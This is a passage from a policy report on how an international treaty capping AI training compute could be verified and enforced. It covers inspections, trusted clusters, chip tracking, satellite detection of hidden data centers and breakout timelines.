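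In Iraq, the two requirements conflicted. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow the government. The inspections therefore never reassured other countries, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces for fear of exposing their weaknesses, while France would not trust limits on Germany without inspections. Coe and Vaynman say that the interwar naval limits worked better because spies could check them reliably. That seems to overstate how reliable the spies were, since the United States missed most of Japan's violations.

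Inspection and secrecy conflict most when the forbidden activity looks like a permitted one and the site holds other secrets. Both are true of data centers. The same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. The building may hold a model's weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone who copies them gets the finished model without paying to train it. It may also hold military work and a company's code and customer data.

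Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to do less harm in an open society where private firms own the sites. By that reasoning, the United States could accept more openness than China, although American companies probably have more valuable models to lose.

### Declaring the work and repeating some of it

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' job into separate claims to check. At a declared site, inspectors must confirm that the owner did the computing it declared, that this computing was within the rules, and that the site did no other large-scale work. They also need to know that no large undeclared site exists, which requires a different kind of search. A violator would choose whichever claim was easiest to fake, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check.

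Declaring where the chips are is easier than declaring what they did. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A full declaration of what the chips did is much more sensitive because it includes the training code, the data and the model itself.

Baker and colleagues propose a *trusted cluster*, a small group of computers that both sides secure. The inspectors supply and operate the chips, so they can trust the results. The host controls the surrounding room, blocking wires and radio signals, searching people as they leave and checking what appears on the screens. The declaration goes in, and only a short answer such as "pass" comes out. One of the schemes in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) combines a similar shared data center with simple monitoring hardware in the data centers under inspection.

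Limiting how much information leaves the inspection room protects a model's weights well. A trillion 8-bit weights take up 8 trillion bits, while a pass or fail result is one bit. The limit protects ideas less well, since a person could describe a new training method in a few sentences. Using a fixed program to run the tests leaks the least, but its designers have to foresee every way to cheat. Human inspectors can follow up on odd results, but they remember what they saw. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually run the tests, since their memory could be wiped afterwards, but they don't know when such systems will be reliable enough.

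The main test inside the trusted cluster is to repeat part of the declared work, an idea that Baker and colleagues take from earlier research, including a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors choose a random stretch between two copies, continue training from the earlier copy with the declared data and code, and check whether the result roughly matches the later copy.

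Repeating a sample of the run takes far less computing than repeating all of it. If 10% of the stretches in the run were false, 29 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% were false, inspectors would need about 300 checks for the same chance.

These figures assume that repeating a false stretch always exposes it. That is too optimistic, because a repeated run matches the original only approximately, and a developer might be able to invent records that pass. Baker and colleagues list better tests for invented records among the unsolved problems. Inspectors would also like to use the same type of chip as the developer, but they may not trust the company that made it. Imitating the chip in software on trusted hardware would cost roughly 10,000 times as much, according to one expert Baker and colleagues interviewed. It would be more practical for the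 developer to adapt its code to the inspectors' chips.

### Accounting for every chip

Repeating a sample of the declared work can show that it is real, but to check that the chips did nothing else, inspectors have to compare the declared computing with all the computing the chips did. Baker and colleagues propose measuring that total from outside the chips, with sensors for power, temperature and electromagnetic signals. Hidden work would make declared jobs look unnecessarily slow, make the chips use more power than those jobs need, or change the pattern of the readings. Power readings reveal little about a model's contents, so a host can accept them more easily than a check of its files.

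The difficulty is measuring a site's computing precisely enough, and the precision inspectors need depends on the cap. Consider a site with 10,000 H100 chips, each performing about 10^15 operations a second, the speed Scher and colleagues assume. If the inspectors' estimate could be off by 5%, a hidden run could use the equivalent of 500 chips without standing out. It would reach 10^24 FLOP in 23 days but take 63 years to reach 10^27 FLOP. To keep a hidden run from reaching 10^24 FLOP for two years, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.16% of the site's computing, the equivalent of 16 chips.

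Baker and colleagues designed their system for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months at the same speed would perform about 10^25 FLOP, so their checks suit a cap of 10^25 or more much better than MIRI's cap of 10^24. Baker and colleagues accept that outside sensors work best where a small share of undeclared computing does no great harm. They expect this mainly in the early years of an agreement, before better algorithms make small amounts of computing more dangerous.

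Inspectors could learn more from network taps, which record a sample of the data that passes between chips or servers. Inspectors would compare this sample with what the declared job should produce. But the most thorough taps would require companies to redesign proprietary hardware next to the chips. Taps are also useless if the data is encrypted and the owner keeps the key.

A tap or sensor could itself be a spying or sabotage device. Both sides could reduce this risk by agreeing on one simple public design, keeping the devices off the internet and taking apart a random sample of them. Precise measurement might require one device per chip, or millions of devices. One device per rack of servers would be cheaper but less exact.

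Because an odd reading would not prove a violation, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown of the cluster. This protects secrets by saving the most revealing checks for cases that raise suspicion. It also lengthens the detection lag, because each step gives a violator more time.

### Telling use from training

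The MIRI draft would let companies keep running existing models, so inspectors need to tell this permitted use, known as inference, from training. Article VII, which covers chip use, relies partly on the fact that, with 2025 methods, chips training a model together exchange far more data than chips answering questions. If inspectors make sure that a group of chips has only slow connections to anything outside the group, it can serve users but can't easily join a large training run.

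Inspectors could check that a data center's chips are wired in groups, with only slow connections between groups. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider this one of the most promising checks. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast connections inside it and very slow ones outside, which they think data centers could set up with minor changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would need to see the chips and cables but not the code, so the check would expose little.

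However, a group that size is too large for the cap in the MIRI draft. At the speed assumed above, 128 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months, and 10^23, the draft's limit for further training of an existing large model, in nine days. Groups of 16 would restore the two-year margin, though the largest models might not run well on so few chips. Methods for training over slow connections also weaken the check, and Scher and Thiergart list them among the main difficulties for verification. Slow connections between groups also wouldn't limit what an isolated group did on its own.

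Under Article VII, the agreement's technical body could also limit how fast chips run or how quickly they access memory. It could restrict the precision of their arithmetic to separate AI from other work, such as scientific simulations that need more exact numbers. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably classify jobs by power use alone if a state tried to disguise them. Temporary access to the code would help inspectors learn what permitted jobs look like, but would also expose the code.

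### Checks built into the chip

A chip could also produce a record of its own work. A feature called *secure boot* ensures that the chip runs only approved low-level software. Another, *confidential computing*, lets several parties feed encrypted data to a program they have all approved, without seeing one another's data. Together, these features could let a chip sign a certificate that a particular model was produced from particular code and data. Inspectors would check the signature without seeing the model. If the features worked, this method would give inspectors the most information about compliance and the least about anything else.

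Baker and colleagues do not think that current or next-generation chips are secure enough. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Inspectors would also have to worry that the chips' designer or manufacturer had left a hidden weakness in them.

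Engineers could go further and design chips that block forbidden work, even at a hidden site. But whoever controlled the blocking mechanism could shut down a rival's data centers. The MIRI draft would let the agreement's Executive Council, whose founding members are the United States and China, deactivate chips remotely. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several governments to approve a shutdown, which would prevent abuse but give a suspected violator a veto if it was one of those governments. They also describe a milder version in which the host approves its own chips' licenses and inspectors see only the approvals.

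Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that chip features secure enough for use between rival states would take two to five years to develop. Less secure versions might take only months. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress by late 2025, so they assumed development would take another two to five years from then. Producing enough new chips might take four years, while adding devices to existing chips could take one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

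In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one type of secure add-on processor in less than two years. Funding has been small. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for such devices in 2024 and another $2 million to $10 million expected for hardware mechanisms after a 2025 announcement.

### Cameras, seals and people

Most of the methods that inspectors could use immediately are old. The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and over 23,000 seals at nuclear sites worldwide. At a data center, cameras and seals could show that nobody had removed chips or opened a monitoring device. Visits during construction could rule out hidden rooms. None of these methods would show what the chips were computing.

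The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations two inspectors permanently at each commercial nuclear power plant. Under the INF missile treaty, inspectors at the factory gates could weigh and scan vehicles but could not enter the factory. Inspectors at a similar post outside a data center could measure its power use, heat and network traffic. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would probably also need physical access to the chips, at least until better technology exists.

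Inspectors could also learn from employees. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. A government that wanted to break the rules on a project that size would need many people to keep quiet. Whistleblower programs could offer rewards and regular private meetings with inspectors, and interviewers could ask only agreed questions to protect other secrets. It would be much harder to get information from a small, carefully chosen team, and AI may reduce the number of people a project needs.

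These approaches make up what Baker and colleagues call six *layers* of verification. The table gives their assessment in mid-2025.

| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of each chip's work | Early versions exist, probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Designs and analysis methods needed |
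| Outside sensors | Power and other readings, plus repeated work | Analysis methods and trusted clusters needed |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees who report violations | Ready to use, effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Inconsistent or revealing answers | Ready to use, effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals, hacking | In use, effectiveness unclear |

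Each fully developed layer is meant to cover every claim on its own, so a violator would have to get past all of them. The layers also support one another, because tampering with a chip requires people who might reveal it. Baker and colleagues judge that the layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. They think a state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

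In early 2025, most of the listed technical problems were receiving little or no research. The UK AI Security Institute had used confidential computing in a pilot project with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to test an AI model privately, and developers had published a limited version of the certificate software. That pilot was far easier than checking a rival state because everyone involved was cooperating.

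*Verification for International AI Governance* gives a more hopeful assessment, in which inspectors could verify some agreements with existing hardware, though others would need major investment. Scher and Thiergart likewise argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. But in Coe and Vaynman's model, the inspected state is afraid to give that access. An agreement signed soon would have to rely heavily on the checks that expose the most secrets.

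### When no check is good enough

Under Article VII, if the technical body decides that no available method gives enough assurance, the owner must power the AI chips off, and inspectors or approved devices must confirm that they stay off. This check reveals almost nothing, because the host can remove its data first and inspectors only have to confirm that the chips are idle. The rule also gives owners a reason to accept more access and help develop better checks, since they can't use their chips otherwise.

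Turning those chips off would also end every legitimate use of them. A government could reject every proposed check to keep a rival's chips off, so the parties would need to agree beforehand on what counts as good enough. A state that threw out the inspectors could also switch its chips back on. Destroying chips would lengthen breakout time much more, but Scher and colleagues don't think the benefit clearly justifies the cost.

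Military and intelligence sites are even harder to inspect. Article VII would let the technical body use more automated checks and fewer foreign visits at sensitive sites, which fits Coe and Vaynman's reasoning about secrets. Scher and colleagues worry that other parties might see this as unfair. A more serious problem is that a state planning a forbidden training run would have good reason to put it at one of these sites, where inspectors see least.

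Keeping AI chips apart from unrelated computers could help, because inspectors would have less reason to enter buildings that hold only ordinary machines. The draft agreement already asks parties to do this. But a military that wanted its own large AI cluster would still have to accept close monitoring, or the other parties would have to accept a weaker guarantee of compliance.

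## How soon would a hidden training run be noticed?

Besides deceiving the inspectors at a declared data center, a state could break a training limit in two ways. In an *open breakout*, it expels the inspectors and starts a forbidden run on declared chips. In a *covert breakout*, it trains on undeclared chips at a site the other parties do not know about. Either way, the state has to obtain chips, house them and train a model, while the other parties have to notice, decide what to do and act.

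| Stage | Open breakout | Covert breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain chips | Already done | Months or years, unless the state hid them before the agreement |
| Build the site | Already done | About 4 months at the fastest pace so far, and 12 for the largest sites |
| Train | Hours to months | Hours to years |
| Others notice | Hours or days | Unknown, and some weapons programs stayed hidden for years |
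| Others decide | Days, if nobody disputes the facts | Probably weeks or more, since the facts will be in dispute |
| Others act | Days for an attack, months or years for sanctions to hurt | The same |

The building times come from recent data center projects and the training times from simple arithmetic. The last three rows are rough judgments based on the history of arms control.

### Open breakout

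Others would notice an open breakout almost at once, so the outcome depends on how quickly the state can train and how quickly others can respond. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a database entry updated in September 2026, puts the capacity of one Google data center in Nebraska at about 199,000 H100-equivalents. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, about 10^15 operations a second per H100, the site would pass 10^24 FLOP in under an hour and a half, 10^25 in 14 hours and 10^27 in 59 days. Epoch AI expects the site to grow to 904,000 H100-equivalents by late 2028, which would cut the time to reach 10^27 FLOP to 13 days.

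These times are somewhat optimistic for a violator, because the site's chips span several generations and might not work together efficiently on one model. But a large country would have other sites too.

A state would not complete a breakout just by passing the cap. Nobody knows how much compute the forbidden system would take. If it took 10^27 FLOP and the parties wanted the same 12-month margin that the Iran deal aimed for, each state could keep only about 32,000 H100-equivalents capable of training together, a sixth of what the Omaha site has now.

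Scher and colleagues admit that leaving chips in existence may make breakout too quick for others to stop. They estimate that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if the parties decommissioned existing chips and the factories that make them. They are still optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement would be enough. But verification would add little in an open breakout, since everyone would already know about it, so stopping one would depend almost entirely on political will.

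Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, because the operator of a large data center can cut power to all its chips from one point. That should work against a company that breaks the rules, but it would not work against a government that had just expelled the inspectors, because the government would control the switch. They assume that each country enforces the agreement at home, and list this among their paper's limitations.

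A government might begin an open breakout without announcing it. It could postpone visits, blame technical faults for missing data or reclassify a site as military, and the other parties could spend weeks arguing over whether it was cheating. Two rules noted by Baker and colleagues would shorten the argument. The parties could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a substantive violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or make the refusal a violation in itself.

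### Counting the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into preventing violations on monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding unmonitored chips. They expect the third task to fail first as violations require less compute. The other two tasks involve chips that someone already knows about. If the parties can track all new production, they need to search for hidden chips mainly when the agreement starts, but any chips they miss at that point stay hidden.

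Epoch AI counted about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, a figure that Koopmanschap and Barten use. It traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace much of this remainder too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

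Someone can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. When Epoch AI cataloged large data centers, it located only 15% of the world's chips. The catalog covered only sites big enough to check through public sources, and a government with access to sales records and building permits should be able to locate a much larger share.

Koopmanschap and Barten use a million chips, enough for ten clusters of 100,000, as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, but the true limit could be higher or lower. The missing chips probably belong to many small owners, so a government would struggle to gather them all in one place. But it could also take chips from a company whose inventory outsiders already know. Inspectors comparing that inventory with the chips on site would find a shortfall, and Scher and colleagues would count even broken chips as working until someone certified their destruction.

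Smuggling makes chips harder to count. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. The tenfold range shows how little outsiders know, and even the low end would be enough for ten sites of 10,000 chips each.

Their draft gives governments 120 days to find and register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The appendix sets a looser schedule, with clusters above 10,000 registered on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the smallest within two years. A cluster of 1,000 chips needs about 12 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, one of 100 needs 117 days, and one of 16 needs two years, so the authorities would register each one just before it could finish a forbidden run. These deadlines would do little good, though, if a government is helping to hide the cluster.

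### What satellites can find

Satellites are the main way to look for data centers without the host's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts (MW), or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that the chance of detection drops sharply below that. Large sites stand out because of their cooling equipment, which they need because chips turn nearly all of their electricity into heat.

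| Site size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Koopmanschap and Barten, if nobody hides the site | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Detectable | Easy to find |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Mostly detectable | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Much harder, since the cooling resembles a hospital's or a hotel's | Unclear |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | No distinctive outward feature | Difficult around and below this size |

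A building of about 2,000 square meters can hold 10,000 H100-equivalents. In a survey of American commercial buildings, 43% of those larger than roughly 18,500 square meters had cooling towers, compared with 3% of the rest. A small building with a large array of cooling towers therefore looks unusual from above.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the 10 MW figure rests on a single open-source study. Joshua Clymer's 2025 program for recognizing data centers in satellite images caught every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it, the largest of which drew 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be well below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten add that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that do not appear in public research.

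There are also reasons to think the figure is too optimistic. Recognizing a data center in a picture is easier than searching a whole country for one, and a program that catches every large data center may still mistake many ordinary buildings for them. Searches of public sources can also miss data centers. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI told readers of its map that some sites are too obscure to turn up in news reports or databases, and that many sites under 100 MW could add up to significant computing. A 100 MW site has about ten times the power of the smallest site that satellites reliably find.

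Electricity use provides a second clue, since data centers draw a large and steady load day and night, but other businesses have similar loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, probably an undercount, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. Smelters and chemical plants also run around the clock. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminum smelter to check that none has become a data center. Smelters are few enough for this to be feasible, but inspecting every site that draws 0.1 MW would be impractical because millions of ordinary businesses use that much power.

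All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider 100,000 difficult to hide. They say concealment has not been studied enough and the uncertainty is large. The range is an expert judgment that nobody has tested against a state that was trying to deceive.

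### A hidden cluster and the cap

How much a hidden cluster of that size matters depends on the limit. The table uses the same speed per chip as before.

| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 117 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
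| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 117 days |

At a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would exceed the limit in little more than a day, before anyone could realistically notice. Even 100 chips would exceed it within four months, and satellites cannot pick out a site that small. At a cap of 10^27, 10,000 chips would need 3.2 years, which gives the other parties time to find them, but 100,000 chips would need only 117 days. Whether a high cap leaves years or months to find a hidden cluster depends on which end of Koopmanschap and Barten's range is right.

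A lower cap makes a large run illegal earlier, which weakens the apparent case for high caps. Suppose a government with 10,000 hidden chips wants a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. Under a cap of 10^24, the run becomes illegal after 28 hours, and others then have more than three years to discover it before the model is finished. Under a cap of 10^27, the run is legal until the model is practically complete. Many small violations of a low cap will go unnoticed, but that is a good trade for earlier notice of large ones as long as the small runs are harmless. Better algorithms will gradually make small runs less likely to be harmless.

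Better algorithms would also help the violator directly. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling by a factor of three a year, the government with 10,000 chips could wait a year and then match the capability of today's 10^27 FLOP run in about 13 months. It would finish about two years after deciding to cheat, instead of 3.2 years. A ban on algorithmic research would be meant to prevent this, but the government could secretly break that ban too.

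Scher and Thiergart warn that as distributed training methods improve, several hidden sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. Partly for this reason, they would rather track chips from the factory than rely on finding secret data centers.

### Why the building phase is the best chance

Construction usually gives outsiders more time to notice a hidden project than the training run does. A hidden site of 100,000 chips could pass 10^25 FLOP in 28 hours, but even the fastest frontier data center took about four months to build. At that pace, construction would take up about 99% of the total time. A 10^27 FLOP run on the same site would take nearly four months, so construction would be about half of the total. Training takes up most of the time only when a cluster is small relative to its compute target.

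Construction also leaves more evidence. The state has to buy chips and cooling equipment, connect the power and employ builders, and much of this is visible from orbit or in financial records. Epoch AI reconstructed the growth of the Omaha site from satellite images, regulatory filings and its knowledge of the chip supply. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* applies the same approach to the largest data centers. These methods would work less well on a secret project, which would not file public plans.

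Spending alone might not reveal a hidden site. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the Omaha site at $9 billion, or about $45,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $450 million, and one with 100,000 about $4.5 billion. A company would struggle to hide either sum from its auditors, but a large military could fit $450 million into a secret budget without much difficulty.

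Nuclear history gives some support for watching construction. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002 while it was still under construction, and the United States, Britain and France announced in 2009 that Iran was building another at Fordow. In both cases other governments had time to respond before the plant produced anything. But in November 2010 North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a finished enrichment plant at Yongbyon, a site that satellites had photographed for decades.

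The warning helps only if construction is already a violation. The draft by Scher and colleagues comes close by requiring parties to declare their clusters and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. It also forbids deliberate concealment that would hinder other countries' satellites and sensors, so an attempt to hide a building could count as evidence regardless of what was inside.

No such warning is possible for a site that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues doubted in 2025 that large secret government AI facilities existed yet, but expected that this could change as governments recognized the strategic importance of AI. A long negotiation would give states time to build them. If the parties tracked all new chips, a hidden site's operators would have trouble replacing old ones. Scher and colleagues put the typical life of an AI chip at only a few years, so this would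 help little during a short pause.

### People who know

Every secret data center has people who know about it, including builders, electricians, suppliers and researchers. Some may share the fear of AI that led to the agreement. Scher and colleagues would let them report anonymously, cancel any secrecy contract that prevented them from reporting, offer asylum to them and their families, and treat retaliation as a violation of the agreement. They also consider paying informants, but worry that governments would see this as bribing citizens to betray their country.

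The value of such a program depends on how many people a project needs and how likely each one is to talk. If every participant independently had a 0.5% chance of reporting the project before it finished, a project with 1,000 people would have a 99% chance of being reported, and a project with 50 people would have a 22% chance. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a government would choose people it trusted and tell most of them very little.

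The Soviet biological weapons program suggests that the chance of exposure can be far lower. If the program averaged 20,000 people over the 14 years before a defector exposed it, that is one decisive defection in 280,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a project with 1,000 people would face about a 0.4% chance of exposure each year. Soviet scientists had little opportunity to leave and no safe way to report. Asylum and protected reporting channels should raise that chance, perhaps by a lot, but nobody has evidence from a closed state to show by how much.

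Experts disagree about how far to rely on these sources. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for international verification at every cluster size from 16 H100-equivalents up. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because much depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices, and they treat satellite images as only a supplement to their six layers of verification. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, including a group aimed at covert projects, but ranks them by an informal judgment of costs and benefits. None of these assessments gives a probability of discovery. In Gan's illustrative example, a 32% chance of timely discovery was enough to deter cheating, but the published evidence does not show whether a real search would have that high a chance.

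### From suspicion to evidence

A satellite image or an informant usually provides only a suspicion. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within 5 days. Once the Executive Council orders a challenge inspection, the host has 24 hours to let inspectors in. During that time, others may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. An accusing government that asked for an explanation before an inspection could therefore have inspectors on site in about six days, plus the time the council took to decide. This is much faster than the 24 days allowed under the Iran deal, but a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would pass 10^24 FLOP in only 28 hours.

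The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any country. If satellites and power records flagged 300 suspicious buildings in one country, checking them all this way would take 15 years. The inspectors would need good intelligence to choose among them, or a government willing to open most of them voluntarily.

A more serious problem is that the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of its own territory. Those inspections matter most because the two countries have the most chips. The draft borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council votes to stop it.

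Scher and colleagues expect both countries to run their own intelligence efforts alongside the agreement, which would partly make up for this. But a government that learned of a secret site from a spy and then faced a veto would have to either expose the spy to convince others or act on evidence nobody else had seen.

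## Do few capable states and few chip makers make enforcement easier?

Inspectors would have far less to search if only a few states could train a frontier model and only a few factories could make the chips. Both conditions roughly hold in 2026, and theories of cooperation predict that they make enforcement easier.

### Why numbers matter

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups are better than large ones at providing things that benefit all their members. Each member of a small group gets a large share of the benefit, so one may find it worth providing even if the others contribute little. Members also notice when somebody stops contributing. In a large group, one member's effort makes no visible difference, and most members leave the work to others.

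Oye gave three reasons why cooperation between states gets harder as their number grows. Finding terms that suit everyone takes more effort. It becomes more likely that at least one state will cheat or fail to control what happens on its own territory. It also becomes harder to punish only the cheater. Two states can respond directly to each other's cheating, but if one state in twenty cheats and the rest respond by abandoning the limit, they hurt one another as well as the cheater.

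The chance that at least one state breaks the limit grows with the number of capable states. Suppose each has a 5% chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is then about 10% with two capable states and about 40% with ten.

Very small groups have their own weakness, which is that they need every member. Twenty states could expel a violator and keep their agreement in force, but an agreement between the United States and China would end if either left.

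### How many states could break a limit?

The United States and China have most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Bernstein, a research firm, found nearly the same ratio, putting China's AI compute in 2025 at 14% of the American level, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Germany, Japan and France, which once led in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal shares of the world's AI clusters in Epoch AI's data for May 2025.

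Leading models come from the same two countries. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. The gap in quality is much smaller than the gap in compute. As of March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese model by only 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

China's sites are small compared with American ones but still large enough to break a compute cap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of the largest American site. At the speed per chip assumed earlier, it could match Grok 4's training compute in 72 days and reach 10^27 FLOP in 144 days, enough to break every cap that has a published number.

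The number of capable states depends heavily on the cap, though. A thousand H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP in 12 days and would cost about $31 million at the price Scher and colleagues give for a 16-chip cluster. Dozens of governments and many companies could afford that, but most of them would be nowhere near the frontier. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up to where they stopped. So about two states could threaten the agreement's purpose by violating it today, but far more could violate its text.

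### Where the chips come from

NVIDIA designs the chips that provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. NVIDIA sends its designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes almost every leading AI chip.

TSMC makes chips by projecting patterns of light onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Scher and colleagues say that most AI chips come from one family of TSMC processes, which probably only two or three plants can run.

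The dies that do arithmetic in an AI chip need data quickly, so the chip also carries high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. Three companies make nearly all HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. In the last major production step, advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the arithmetic dies and memory stacks side by side on a base with very dense wiring. Koopmanschap and Barten note that no other company can do this at a comparable scale or with as few failures.

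### Following a chip from the factory

With so few plants, inspectors could start following each chip before it is finished. Under Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues, monitoring begins where companies make the arithmetic dies and the memory. It continues through testing, packaging, assembly into servers and sale, and ends when the chip is in a declared data center. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Production of phone chips and other ordinary products could continue, since an AI chip is easy to recognize by its large amount of HBM and its circuits for multiplying tables of numbers.

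Inspectors could also compare the parts delivered with the chips made, much as nuclear inspectors compare the uranium entering a plant with what leaves it. Each NVIDIA Blackwell chip uses two compute dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If memory makers shipped 80,000 stacks to a packaging plant and the plant reported 9,000 finished chips, inspectors would ask what happened to the other 8,000 stacks, enough for 1,000 more chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates, without access to the plants, how many wafers and how much packaging and HBM the leading designers used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025.

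Faulty parts complicate this kind of accounting. Some dies always fail, so a plant could record good dies as failures and ship them elsewhere. Inspectors would need to see the rejects destroyed.

The accounting would also have to be extremely accurate. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that NVIDIA will produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100s. Stanford HAI puts the whole world's stock at 17.1 million, so tracking would cover most of the world's compute within a year or two of starting. But if 1% of NVIDIA's output went missing, the lost chips would equal 230,000 H100s, more than Google has at its Omaha site. Even 0.1% would be enough to pass 10^24 FLOP in about 12 hours, or 10^27 in 17 months.

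Koopmanschap and Barten argue that chip tracking does not stop working at any particular cluster size, because inspectors follow each chip individually. They accept that stealing enough chips gets easier as the number needed falls. The figures for NVIDIA suggest this matters a lot under a low cap, where inspectors could tolerate the loss of only a tiny fraction of production.

A state could try to avoid tracking by building a secret chip factory. Koopmanschap and Barten judge this infeasible for frontier chips today because the plant would have to be so large and complex, and they expect it to remain infeasible for some years. ASML's monopoly helps, since inspectors could count its machines and check where each one went. As the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, a simpler factory making weaker chips might be enough, and it would be easier to hide. It would still be larger and easier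 to find than the data center it supplied.

### China's own chips

China has a substitute for each step of the supply chain, though none is as good.

| Step | World leader | China's substitute in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | NVIDIA | Huawei's Ascend chips, the best of which has about half the speed of an H100 |
| Lithography | ASML's EUV machines | Older machines that make several passes for each layer |
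| Making the dies | TSMC | SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at about half the density of circuits |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, whose HBM is at an early stage |

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing speed of 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of NVIDIA's output, and at most 6% given the uncertainty in the estimate. The main constraint is memory. About 430,000 of the chips would use foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in, and 750,000 would use slower, ordinary memory. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output might stay at around 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028.

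Even these estimates may be slightly high, because Epoch AI assumes enough Chinese-made HBM for 240,000 chips. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. Leaving out those 240,000 chips would lower Huawei's total by 16%.

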